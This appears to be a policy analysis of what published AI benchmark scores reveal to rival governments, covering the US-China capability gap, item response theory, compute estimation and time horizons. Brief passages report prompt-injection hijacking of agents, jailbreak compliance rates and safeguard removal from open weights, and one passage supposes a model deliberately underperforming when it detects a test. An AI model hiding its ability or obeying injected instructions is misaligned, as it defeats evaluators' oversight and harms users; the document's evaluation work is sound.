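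The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so published weights help the United States more than China. American officials can examine China's strongest published models directly, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, but Chinese officials have to judge America's best models through customer access or scores. Weights also show how large a model is, and therefore roughly what hardware it needs to run. They don't show how much computing power was used to train it, or whether a Chinese company has stronger models it hasn't released.

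### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Nobody outside the company could use the model, but rivals could learn a great deal about it from the manuscripts, even without a published benchmark score.

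The release showed that OpenAI had a model well beyond the range of existing tests. Astra had already scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, so even a perfect score from the new model would have added almost no information, whereas open research problems have no such ceiling. A rival that had put the chance of an American company having such a model at 5% would have gained log₂(20), or 4.3 bits, of information on that question from the manuscripts.

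The results in the manuscripts were also hard to doubt, because any competent mathematician can check a proof, whereas readers of a score have to trust the tester's questions and grading. About 45% of the papers came with code that a computer can use to check the proof, according to the Xena Project, a blog on computer-checked mathematics. The error s in the formula is therefore close to zero for these results.

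Mowshowitz's October post, *New Math from OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. So the model solved or made some progress on about 9% of them without elaborate prompting. The manuscripts also provided partial item-level results, since they showed which problems the model had solved and how. A Chinese mathematician or AI model can learn from these arguments, which an average score doesn't contain.

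A demonstration is much less informative when nobody reports the failures. Anthropic announced that its newest model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. These results show what the model can do at its best, but without a count of attempts a rival can't tell how often it succeeds. Even OpenAI's release gave a foreign defence ministry only indirect evidence about cyberattacks or weapons, because it covered one subject and OpenAI chose the problems.

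### What the public record leaves out

Official scores can add the most information when a model has no public record. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that outsiders could not independently test Anthropic's Mythos 5 because the company had not released it publicly.

How much published test scores reveal to rivals depends heavily on when they are published. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) appeared on 2 December. A government institute that published as soon as it got access would have given rivals three weeks' notice of the model. That is a modest head start, but it could be much longer for models that companies keep in-house.

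Public results also leave a gap in showing how models perform with safeguards removed. When Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request, a tester could have the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index. If the index were a simple pass rate, the substitution could have lowered Fable 5's score by at most 8 points, and probably by much less, since the older model would have solved some of the same tasks. The effect could be far larger on a test made up only of cyberattack or biology tasks.

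Testers who work with the developers have started to fill this gap in public. SecureBio tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards and found no distinct increase in biological capability over earlier models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests the British institute ran with the cyber safeguards disabled, on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests and that an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every one.

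If those were 12 independent attempts, a model with a true success rate of only 78% would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of completing them all. The result sets a lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's ability but not an upper one. Because the result is already public, a second government that reported a similar one would reveal little.

Less is public about tests in secret domains, such as cyberattacks on military networks or the design of weapons. Public tests use simulated targets and questions that their writers considered safe enough to discuss. If a defence ministry tests models on copies of its own networks or with classified weapons data, outsiders can use public tests only to guess at the results, so even a yes/no statement about them could be valuable to a rival state.

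Governments also keep some benchmarks private. Scores on these add information mainly when models already do well on the hardest public questions, or when developers have chosen flattering tests, as CAISI's work on DeepSeek showed. They add less now than when most leaderboards relied on public questions, because commercial testers also run private tests. How much a rival learns from them depends on whether the government's benchmark covers skills that the commercial tests miss.

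Public figures for the training compute of individual closed models are mostly outside estimates, even after OpenAI published its training loss in November. Training loss measures how well a model predicts text. An official test score would not reveal training compute directly, though a rival could try to infer the hardware from the score. The table shows how much of each kind of information was public in early December 2026.

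| Kind of information | Status | What a rival can see |
|---|---|---|
| General ability of released closed models | Public | Fable 5.2 at 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and 174 on Epoch's |
| Ability of open-weight models | Public | Anyone with enough hardware can run any test |
| Pace of progress in released models | Public | 14 points a year on Epoch's index; release dates |
| Each country's computing power | Partly public | Estimates from chip shipments and sales |
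| Training compute of a particular closed model | Mostly hidden | Outside estimates; sometimes confirmation that it passed 10²⁶ operations |
| Dangerous capabilities of released models | Partly public | Company verdicts and some scores |
| Results with safeguards removed | Partly public | Selected tests by AISI and SecureBio |
| Unreleased models | Mostly hidden | What companies choose to show, such as the October manuscripts |
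| Private benchmarks | Partly public | Many of the scores, but not the questions |
| Tests on military networks or with classified weapons data | Hidden | Nothing direct |

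## What scores show about capability and the gap between countries

In May 2026 CAISI estimated that the most capable Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind the best American ones. It combined each model's task results into one ability estimate, then converted the difference between the two countries into months. The estimate in months is much less certain than the ability estimates.

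### From a grid of results to one ability figure

CAISI starts with a grid that has a row for each model, a column for each task, and a mark wherever a model solved or failed a task. A plain average would treat an easy task like a hard one, and it would be unfair to models that attempted different tasks. Item response theory avoids both problems by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together. CAISI uses the simplest version, in which a task has only one parameter, its difficulty:

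p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the probability that the model solves the task, θ (theta) is the model's ability, δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, and e is a constant equal to about 2.718. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. Software searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit the grid. A model that solves half of a hard set of tasks therefore gets a higher θ than one that solves half of an easy set.

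The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Adding a fixed amount to θ multiplies the odds on every task by the same factor. CAISI sets its scale so that a 400-point gain multiplies the odds by ten and a 200-point gain roughly triples them, which is why a 50% chance becomes 75% and then 90% in the earlier example. If a model succeeds at a harder task 10% of the time, a model 200 points stronger succeeds roughly 25% of the time, and one 400 points stronger succeeds roughly 50% of the time.

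Old benchmarks become too easy, so CAISI also needs a way to compare models that took different tests. Models that took both the old and new tests provide the link. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked two such links and found them weak. Seven models had taken two versions of a test from the evaluator METR that estimates the length of task a model can complete. A doubling on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. For MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the result depended on whether he compared odds or percentages. He calculates that detecting a 10% distortion would take about 23 to 31 models with scores on both tests. But he approves of CAISI's design, which fixes the software and the amount of text each model may use.

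The number of models tested also affects how reliable the scores are. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of tests and models. Some popular estimation tools gave unreliable rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities were close together. CAISI had 35 models, far fewer than the thousands of students who sit an exam. However, CAISI used a one-parameter version of item response theory, which needs less data than more elaborate versions, and large gaps between models should be less affected than narrow ones.

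### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains and published the results on 1 May 2026.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench (non-public) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
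| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (non-public) | 46% | not given | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| All | Ability in points | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1,260 |

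GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93% chance of solving it. Their benchmark pass rates are much closer than that, partly because many tasks are so easy or so hard that both models get the same result.

Two of the nine benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, use tasks that the public can't see. CAISI built PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, wrote the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 and keeps this set "semi-private", so a few outside parties may have seen them. CAISI also built the cyber benchmark from 285 hacking challenges on a platform at Arizona State University. It ran V4 Pro on only some of these and used the statistical model to estimate its results on the rest.

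CAISI gives each domain the same weight, and each benchmark the same weight within its domain. If only these nine tests counted, the cyber test and the abstract puzzles would each carry 20%, and each mathematics test less than 7%. The chart of progress over time covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older tests.

CAISI took some care to treat the Chinese model fairly. It ran the model with the developer's recommended settings and, to check for errors, reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where it could compare costs.

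### How points become months

CAISI reported that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. Its chart shows a similar gap between the two countries' frontiers, with the American frontier usually about eight months ahead.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If GPT-5's score is about 800 points, the best American models gained about 460 points in eight and a half months, or 54 a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's 95% interval of ±28 points equals only about two weeks of progress either way, so chance accounts for a small part of the uncertainty in the eight-month figure.

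The method of matching matters more, because companies release models at intervals and two models rarely have the same ability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer, compares three ways of dating the gap: using the release date of the American model just above the Chinese one, using that of the American model just below it, and measuring the distance between trend lines fitted to each country. For Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, these methods give 4.4, 5.3 and 6.1 months on a preliminary Epoch score. On the Artificial Analysis index, the writer puts the gap at about 1.5 months by matching models and 2.9 months by trend lines.

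An eight-point gap in Epoch's scores can correspond to different lengths of time. Epoch AI (2026) reported in May that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of eight points, or four months, since January. At Epoch's figure of 14 points a year for frontier progress, the same gap would equal nearly seven months. GPT-5.5 scores about eight points above GPT-5, and OpenAI released it more than eight months later.

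All these figures measure how long ago American models had the ability that Chinese models have now. A government planning its defences may care more about how long China will take to match today's best American model. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line and estimated that Chinese models would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. That forecast is weaker evidence than the figures for the current gap because it assumes that the Chinese trend continues unchanged.

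### The assessment of GLM-5.2

On 17 July CAISI published a broader report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier. The June instruction to stop publishing evidently did not end CAISI's reports on Chinese models. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months.

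CAISI estimated that the gap in cyber tasks was only about four months, since GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, from February. It based this estimate on a separate statistical model fitted only to cyber benchmarks. GLM-5.2 still did far worse than the best American models at writing working attacks. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting a given flaw in the engine behind the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks and GPT-5.5 41%.

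The report also covers agent security, which is how well a model resists hidden instructions in the emails or documents it handles for a user. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI searched for new attacks with an automated system, the model resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American models.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for the same kind of work without stating a harmful purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. These results are a minimum estimate of the danger, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

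In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, but did not give a lag in months. The best American model solved over 20% more cyber and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow an attacker's instructions. That model also complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. In the accompanying press release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." CAISI's 2026 reports are more neutral in tone than this one and explain their methods in more detail.

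The May and July reports use different sets of benchmarks, so a reader can't safely conclude that the gap shrank from eight months to six. The July report drops ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had been far behind, and adds ExploitBench. It also uses 15 benchmarks for the overall trend instead of 16.

### What Beijing learns

Every American model in the May report was already on sale, so the report's scores added little to the public baseline. CAISI's score for GPT-5.5 has a standard error of about 14 points. If uncertainty about elicitation adds an error of 44 points, as in the earlier example, the total rises to about 46. With that larger error, the score gives about 0.4 bits of information to a rival whose own estimate has a standard deviation of 40 points.

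The non-public tests add a little to this. Nobody in Beijing could have run PortBench to get GPT-5.5's score of 78%, but an analyst could pay for access to the model, ask it to rewrite some programs, and get a fair idea of its ability. The results are probably more useful to China for what they show about its own models. DeepSeek's engineers could neither run these tests nor train on them, and they learned that V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 points at rewriting software and by 17 on abstract puzzles. They could use that to decide what to improve, although the scores don't show which tasks the model failed or why.

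The July report revealed more about American models. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards, the filters a company runs around a model to block dangerous requests, switched off. Paying customers can't turn these filters off, and most of them could not use Mythos Preview at all.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored about the same on PortBench (80% and 78%). GPT-5.5 did better on the hacking challenges (71% against 66%), and Mythos Preview was well ahead on ExploitBench (57% against 41%). A foreign defence ministry could infer that the advantage of Mythos Preview, which was restricted, over GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, lay mainly in writing attacks on software. That is more specific than anything in the May report. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) had already described both models as among the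 largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, so the inference would not have been a complete surprise.

### What Washington learns

Because American officials can run China's open-weight models themselves, they learned how the models perform, what they cost to run and how easily someone can misuse them. They could also check the developers' claims. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as falling between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it well behind even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

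DeepSeek's assessment of V4 was more modest than CAISI's report implied. CAISI wrote that DeepSeek's data put V4 Pro about level with American models from two months earlier. But DeepSeek states in its technical paper that V4 trails the best models by about three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore disagree by about two to five months, not six.

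Published scores do not show what Chinese companies have built but not released. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) called China's progress towards the frontier one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. CAISI's May chart compares only publicly released models, whether Chinese or American. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their strongest models in mid-2026. If so, the gap between the two countries' laboratories was wider than the published one.

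American officials also depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish weights. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, CAISI would have to test their models as a customer, the way Beijing tests American models.

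### The dispute over eight months

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that three benchmarks account for most of the gap: the hacking challenges, which CAISI ran only in part for V4 Pro; PortBench, which outsiders can't check; and ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI scored differently from the public leaderboard. They point out that Epoch's index has shown a gap of about three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. They also argue that CAISI's simple test software understates what all the models can do, since developers train them to work in fuller coding tools such as Claude Code. Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

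CAISI's older results support the point about the three benchmarks. In December 2025 CAISI published scores for GPT-5 alongside those of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. GPT-5 got 63% on SWE-bench Verified, 87% on GPQA and about 92% on each of two mathematics tests. V4 Pro later got 74%, 90%, 97% and 96% on the same four benchmarks. So V4 Pro beat GPT-5, the model it supposedly equals, on every benchmark the two tables share, and its results on other benchmarks must have pulled its overall figure down. CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations, though, which would make this comparison unfair to GPT-5.

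*China is falling behind in the AI race*, from the technology news site The Decoder, challenges a different part of the report. CAISI's chart shows the gap between the countries widening, whereas the Artificial Analysis index shows it holding fairly steady. The article adds that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda." That possibility is reasonable to keep in mind, since CAISI is a government body tasked with comparing American and "adversary" AI, but it doesn't show that the figures are wrong.

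CAISI does not appear to have answered these critics in public, but its report partly defends the choice of benchmarks by stating that CAISI chose them all before seeing any results. The results on the three disputed tests are also somewhat more credible because V4 Pro did badly on all of them although they cover quite different skills, and because DeepSeek could not have trained on the two non-public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public benchmarks with a separate set of private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The post cautions that outside companies sometimes host open models badly, which could exaggerate the gap on private tests. CAISI avoided that problem by hosting the models itself.

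The British results are an independent check on cyber ability. UK AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and found V4 Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. It also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4 Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released.

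The lag is much shorter on the Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, dates each open model by the first closed model to reach the same score. The table compares the estimates for the two Chinese models.

| Method | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, all domains | about 8 months | about 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber only | not given | about 4 months |
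| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Developer's own claim | 3 to 6 months | about 1 to 2 months, coding only |

Eight months is a high but plausible estimate of V4 Pro's lag. The lag seems to be longest on long or unfamiliar tasks and shortest on the popular benchmarks that developers watch. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. A rival who reads only the eight-month estimate learns less than it seems, because another careful tester could have published an estimate of five months.

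The estimates also go out of date quickly. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out six days after the GLM-5.2 report and found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks. K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The two institutes warned that K3's overall cyber score had a wide margin of error because it was based only on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks.

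### How scores mislead

A model can score well on a public benchmark because its training data contained the questions. If it has memorised a share c of the tasks and would otherwise solve a share p, its score rises to p + c(1 − p). A model that would score 60% without memorisation reaches 64% if it has memorised a tenth of the tasks and 72% if it has memorised three tenths. If all the tasks were equally hard, those increases would equal about 30 and 94 points on CAISI's scale, or roughly two weeks and two months of American progress. Modest contamination therefore can't explain a gap of many months by itself. Contamination can also be accidental, because developers collect training text from the internet, where people post test questions and answers.

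Developers can also aim at a test without seeing its questions. scaling01 notes that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Companies can train models directly on these skills because the results can be checked automatically. Another possible shortcut is distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one, which Anthropic has reported Chinese laboratories doing with its models. Distillation may give the weaker model real abilities, so a higher score can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how well the company would do without a stronger model to copy.

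Companies can mislead readers by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranked models by users' votes, had let a few large companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each get a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. The site's operators disputed parts of the study.

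According to *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), readers who compare open and closed models now rely most on the Artificial Analysis index. The company runs the tests itself, which makes it harder for developers to report only their best results. Developers now do this in launch announcements instead. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent skills, and none covered cyberattacks, biology or long documents. A rival who took the list at face value would have thought that China had nearly caught up.

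Weak elicitation, by contrast, lowers scores. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10% lower. UK AISI made no special effort to tune its set-up for open-weight models and admits that it probably underestimated them slightly. Using the same plain set-up for every model makes the comparison consistent, but may favour the models that suit it. Brand and Lambert would rather give each model the tools and prompts that suit it best. That would come closer to what a determined foreign user could achieve, but would add another source of error, because testers would tune some models better than others.

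A low score can also be deliberate. A developer might want its model to stay below a threshold that triggers legal duties, a government might want its rivals to underestimate it, and a model might perform worse when it detects a test. An average can't distinguish these cases from ordinary weakness, but results on individual questions or tasks sometimes can. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains that a model is behaving strangely if it fails easy tasks while solving much harder ones, even if its total score is unremarkable.

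The United States would gain little by understating the ability of models on sale, because Beijing can test those itself. Understating could work for an unreleased model, where the published score may be the only evidence. For the same reason, a government that publishes an honest average for such a model can't easily prove that it is honest without releasing the details that would help a rival most.

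## What scores show about computing power and the pace of progress

Test scores are a good guide to how fast a country's models are improving but a poor guide to its computing power. A score measures a model's ability almost directly. Inferring computing power from that ability is harder because developers can make models more capable in several ways that need no extra chips.

### From a training run to a score

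A language model does most of its learning in pretraining, when it reads an enormous amount of text and practises predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Scaling laws are the regular relationships that researchers have found between loss and the size of a model, the amount of text and the computing power that went into it. The simplest is

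loss = a / Cᵇ

Here C is the number of computing operations in the training run, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. The exponent b is small. If it is 0.05, a run ten times as large lowers the loss by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase lowers the remaining loss by about 11% again. A developer that added the same number of chips every year would therefore see its loss fall more slowly each year. Benchmark scores usually rise as loss falls, though not in fixed proportion.

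Anyone who knows how many parameters a model has and how many tokens it was trained on can estimate C, the number of operations used in training. *Retrieval Capabilities of Large Language Models Scale with Pretraining FLOPs* (2025) uses the common approximation C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) splits the six into two operations for making a prediction and four for working out how to correct the parameters. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly more than the threshold in California's SB 53.

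Developers of closed models rarely publish how much computing power they used for training or how efficient their training methods were. A rival could instead use a published score to estimate how much computing power a model of that ability would normally need. This is an estimate of effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A developer that doubles its efficiency can get the same score with half the physical computing power, and a rival couldn't tell from the score alone that it had done so.

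Training has become much more efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public methods and text collections from each year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved results as much as a 12.0-fold increase in computing power, and better model design as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, the 2025 data and designs needed about one forty-fourth of the computing power that those from 2019 needed for the same result.

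Those runs were ten million times smaller than one at the SB 53 threshold, which limits what they show about the largest models. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a design change has the same effect as multiplying computing power by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A rival that tests a published method only in small runs may badly misjudge how much it helps a company that uses it at full scale.

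### Scores that rise without more pretraining

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If those are points on Epoch AI's index, the gap equals about a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. Reinforcement learning also uses chips, but the pretraining formula doesn't include them.

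Open-weight models, whose loss outsiders can measure, also improve when loss stays the same. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss as among the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. About half of the progress therefore seems to come from outside pretraining, although Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models.

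Longer thinking at answer time also raises scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scores much higher on the Artificial Analysis index at maximum effort than at low effort, though the training compute is the same. A rival that did not know the effort setting could wrongly infer from the higher score that the company had a much bigger data centre.

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher model, moves part of the computing to whoever runs the teacher. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* calculates the total number of operations as 6 × the student's parameters × tokens plus 2 × the teacher's parameters × tokens. For a student with 100 billion parameters, a teacher with one trillion, and ten trillion tokens, the student's share is 6 × 10²⁴ operations and the teacher's is 2 × 10²⁵. If a Chinese developer were only a customer of the American company that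 owned the teacher, more than three quarters of the computing would happen on the American company's chips. A real customer would probably collect far fewer tokens, but the formula also leaves out the computing used to train the teacher.

### Working back to chips

Suppose a rival knows a model's effective compute to within a factor of 2 and its developer's training efficiency to within a factor of 3. Both are one standard deviation, and the errors are independent. Physical compute is effective compute divided by efficiency. On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction, and the squares of the two errors add:

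√((log₂ 2)² + (log₂ 3)²) = √(1 + 2.51) ≈ 1.87 doublings

The rival can estimate physical compute only to within a factor of about 3.7 (2 to the power 1.87). If its best guess is 10²⁷ operations, there is a two-in-three chance that the true figure lies between 2.7 × 10²⁶ and 3.7 × 10²⁷, and a 90% chance that it is within a factor of about 8.5 of the guess.

A more precise score would only partly narrow a rival's estimate of physical compute, because the rival would still be uncertain about efficiency. Even a perfect measure of effective compute would leave physical compute uncertain by a factor of 3. If a newly published score cut the rival's uncertainty about effective compute from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2, its uncertainty about physical compute would fall only from a factor of 5.9 to 3.7.

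*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) seems to come closest to a published method for inferring hardware from a score. It estimates how many parameters a closed model has. The idea is that a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem but has to store a fact such as the year an obscure museum was founded, and storage takes parameters. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and put them to 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the model's size, so one can estimate a closed model's size from its share of correct answers.

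Li tested the method by leaving out open models and predicting their size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% interval was about a factor of 3 in either direction. Ordinary benchmarks would predict size much less accurately. Li cites evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU, whereas the number of obscure facts that a model of a given size can recall hardly changed over time. The method underestimates the size of models that refuse many questions.

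To estimate training compute, a rival would need the number of training tokens as well as the model's size. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Training compute depends on that active share, but Li found that factual recall follows the total more closely, so the rival would need to know the active share too. If the rival knew the tokens and the active share each to within a factor of 2, the combined error would be a factor of about 3.3, hardly better than in the first example. Anyone can run Li's questions on a model that is on sale, but an institute that published a factual-recall score for an unreleased model would give rivals a rough estimate of that model's size.

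### Satellite images, chip sales and filings

Rivals have better ways to count chips than test scores. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI bought high-resolution satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around each building. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units show roughly how much power the computers inside can draw. Epoch AI excluded the northern zone, where the buildings had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers, and estimated a total capacity of 286 megawatts for the remaining four buildings. Water vapour above one cooling tower and blurred fan blades in another image suggested that the site was running, although one of the four buildings showed no sign of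 it yet.

They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the company would have installed, assuming four months between sale and use. The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips, with the combined computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s (90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000). Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

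An estimate like this also gives an upper limit on the size of any single training run at the site. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If every chip at Horinger trained one model for 90 days at a third of its rated speed, the run would use about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The same run on Colossus 2 would use about 3 × 10²⁷. Satellite images can't show whether a site is training one model, training twenty, or answering customers' questions.

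National totals are rougher. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiplied chip counts by performance per chip and put Huawei's total computing power at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centres and found over 24 gigawatts of capacity, against 56 in the United States. That is more than 40% of the American figure, but it includes data centres of every kind. China is much further behind in Epoch's count of AI computing power alone.

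Filings like Nvidia's help Beijing more than Washington because, as Everlyn and colleagues point out, the biggest tenant of China's data centres doesn't file such reports, and several of its largest landlords have never listed their shares. Published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. The table compares the main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it measures | 90% range |
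|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score (the worked example) | Operations used to train one model | About 8.5 times either way |
| Factual recall (Li) | Parameters in one model | About 3 times either way |
| Satellite images and chip sales (Cottier and Bye) | Chips at one site | About 2 times either way |
| Nvidia's filings | Worldwide sales | Narrow, but with no link to any one model |

### Time horizons

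A rival that only wants to know how fast American models are improving can ignore most of this. It doesn't need to know whether better chips or better methods raised one score to estimate the next. As the earlier arithmetic showed, errors that a tester repeats every time cancel out when a reader compares scores.

The best-known series comes from METR, which measures each model's time horizon. METR has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful attempts take. Models then attempt the same tasks. They usually succeed at short ones and fail at long ones, and the time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers who developed the method, gives the example of a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That figure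 is the time a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year (*METR Time Horizons*). The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. Those two figures would imply a doubling every 4.2 months, but they aren't strictly comparable because METR used new and harder tasks for the latest models.

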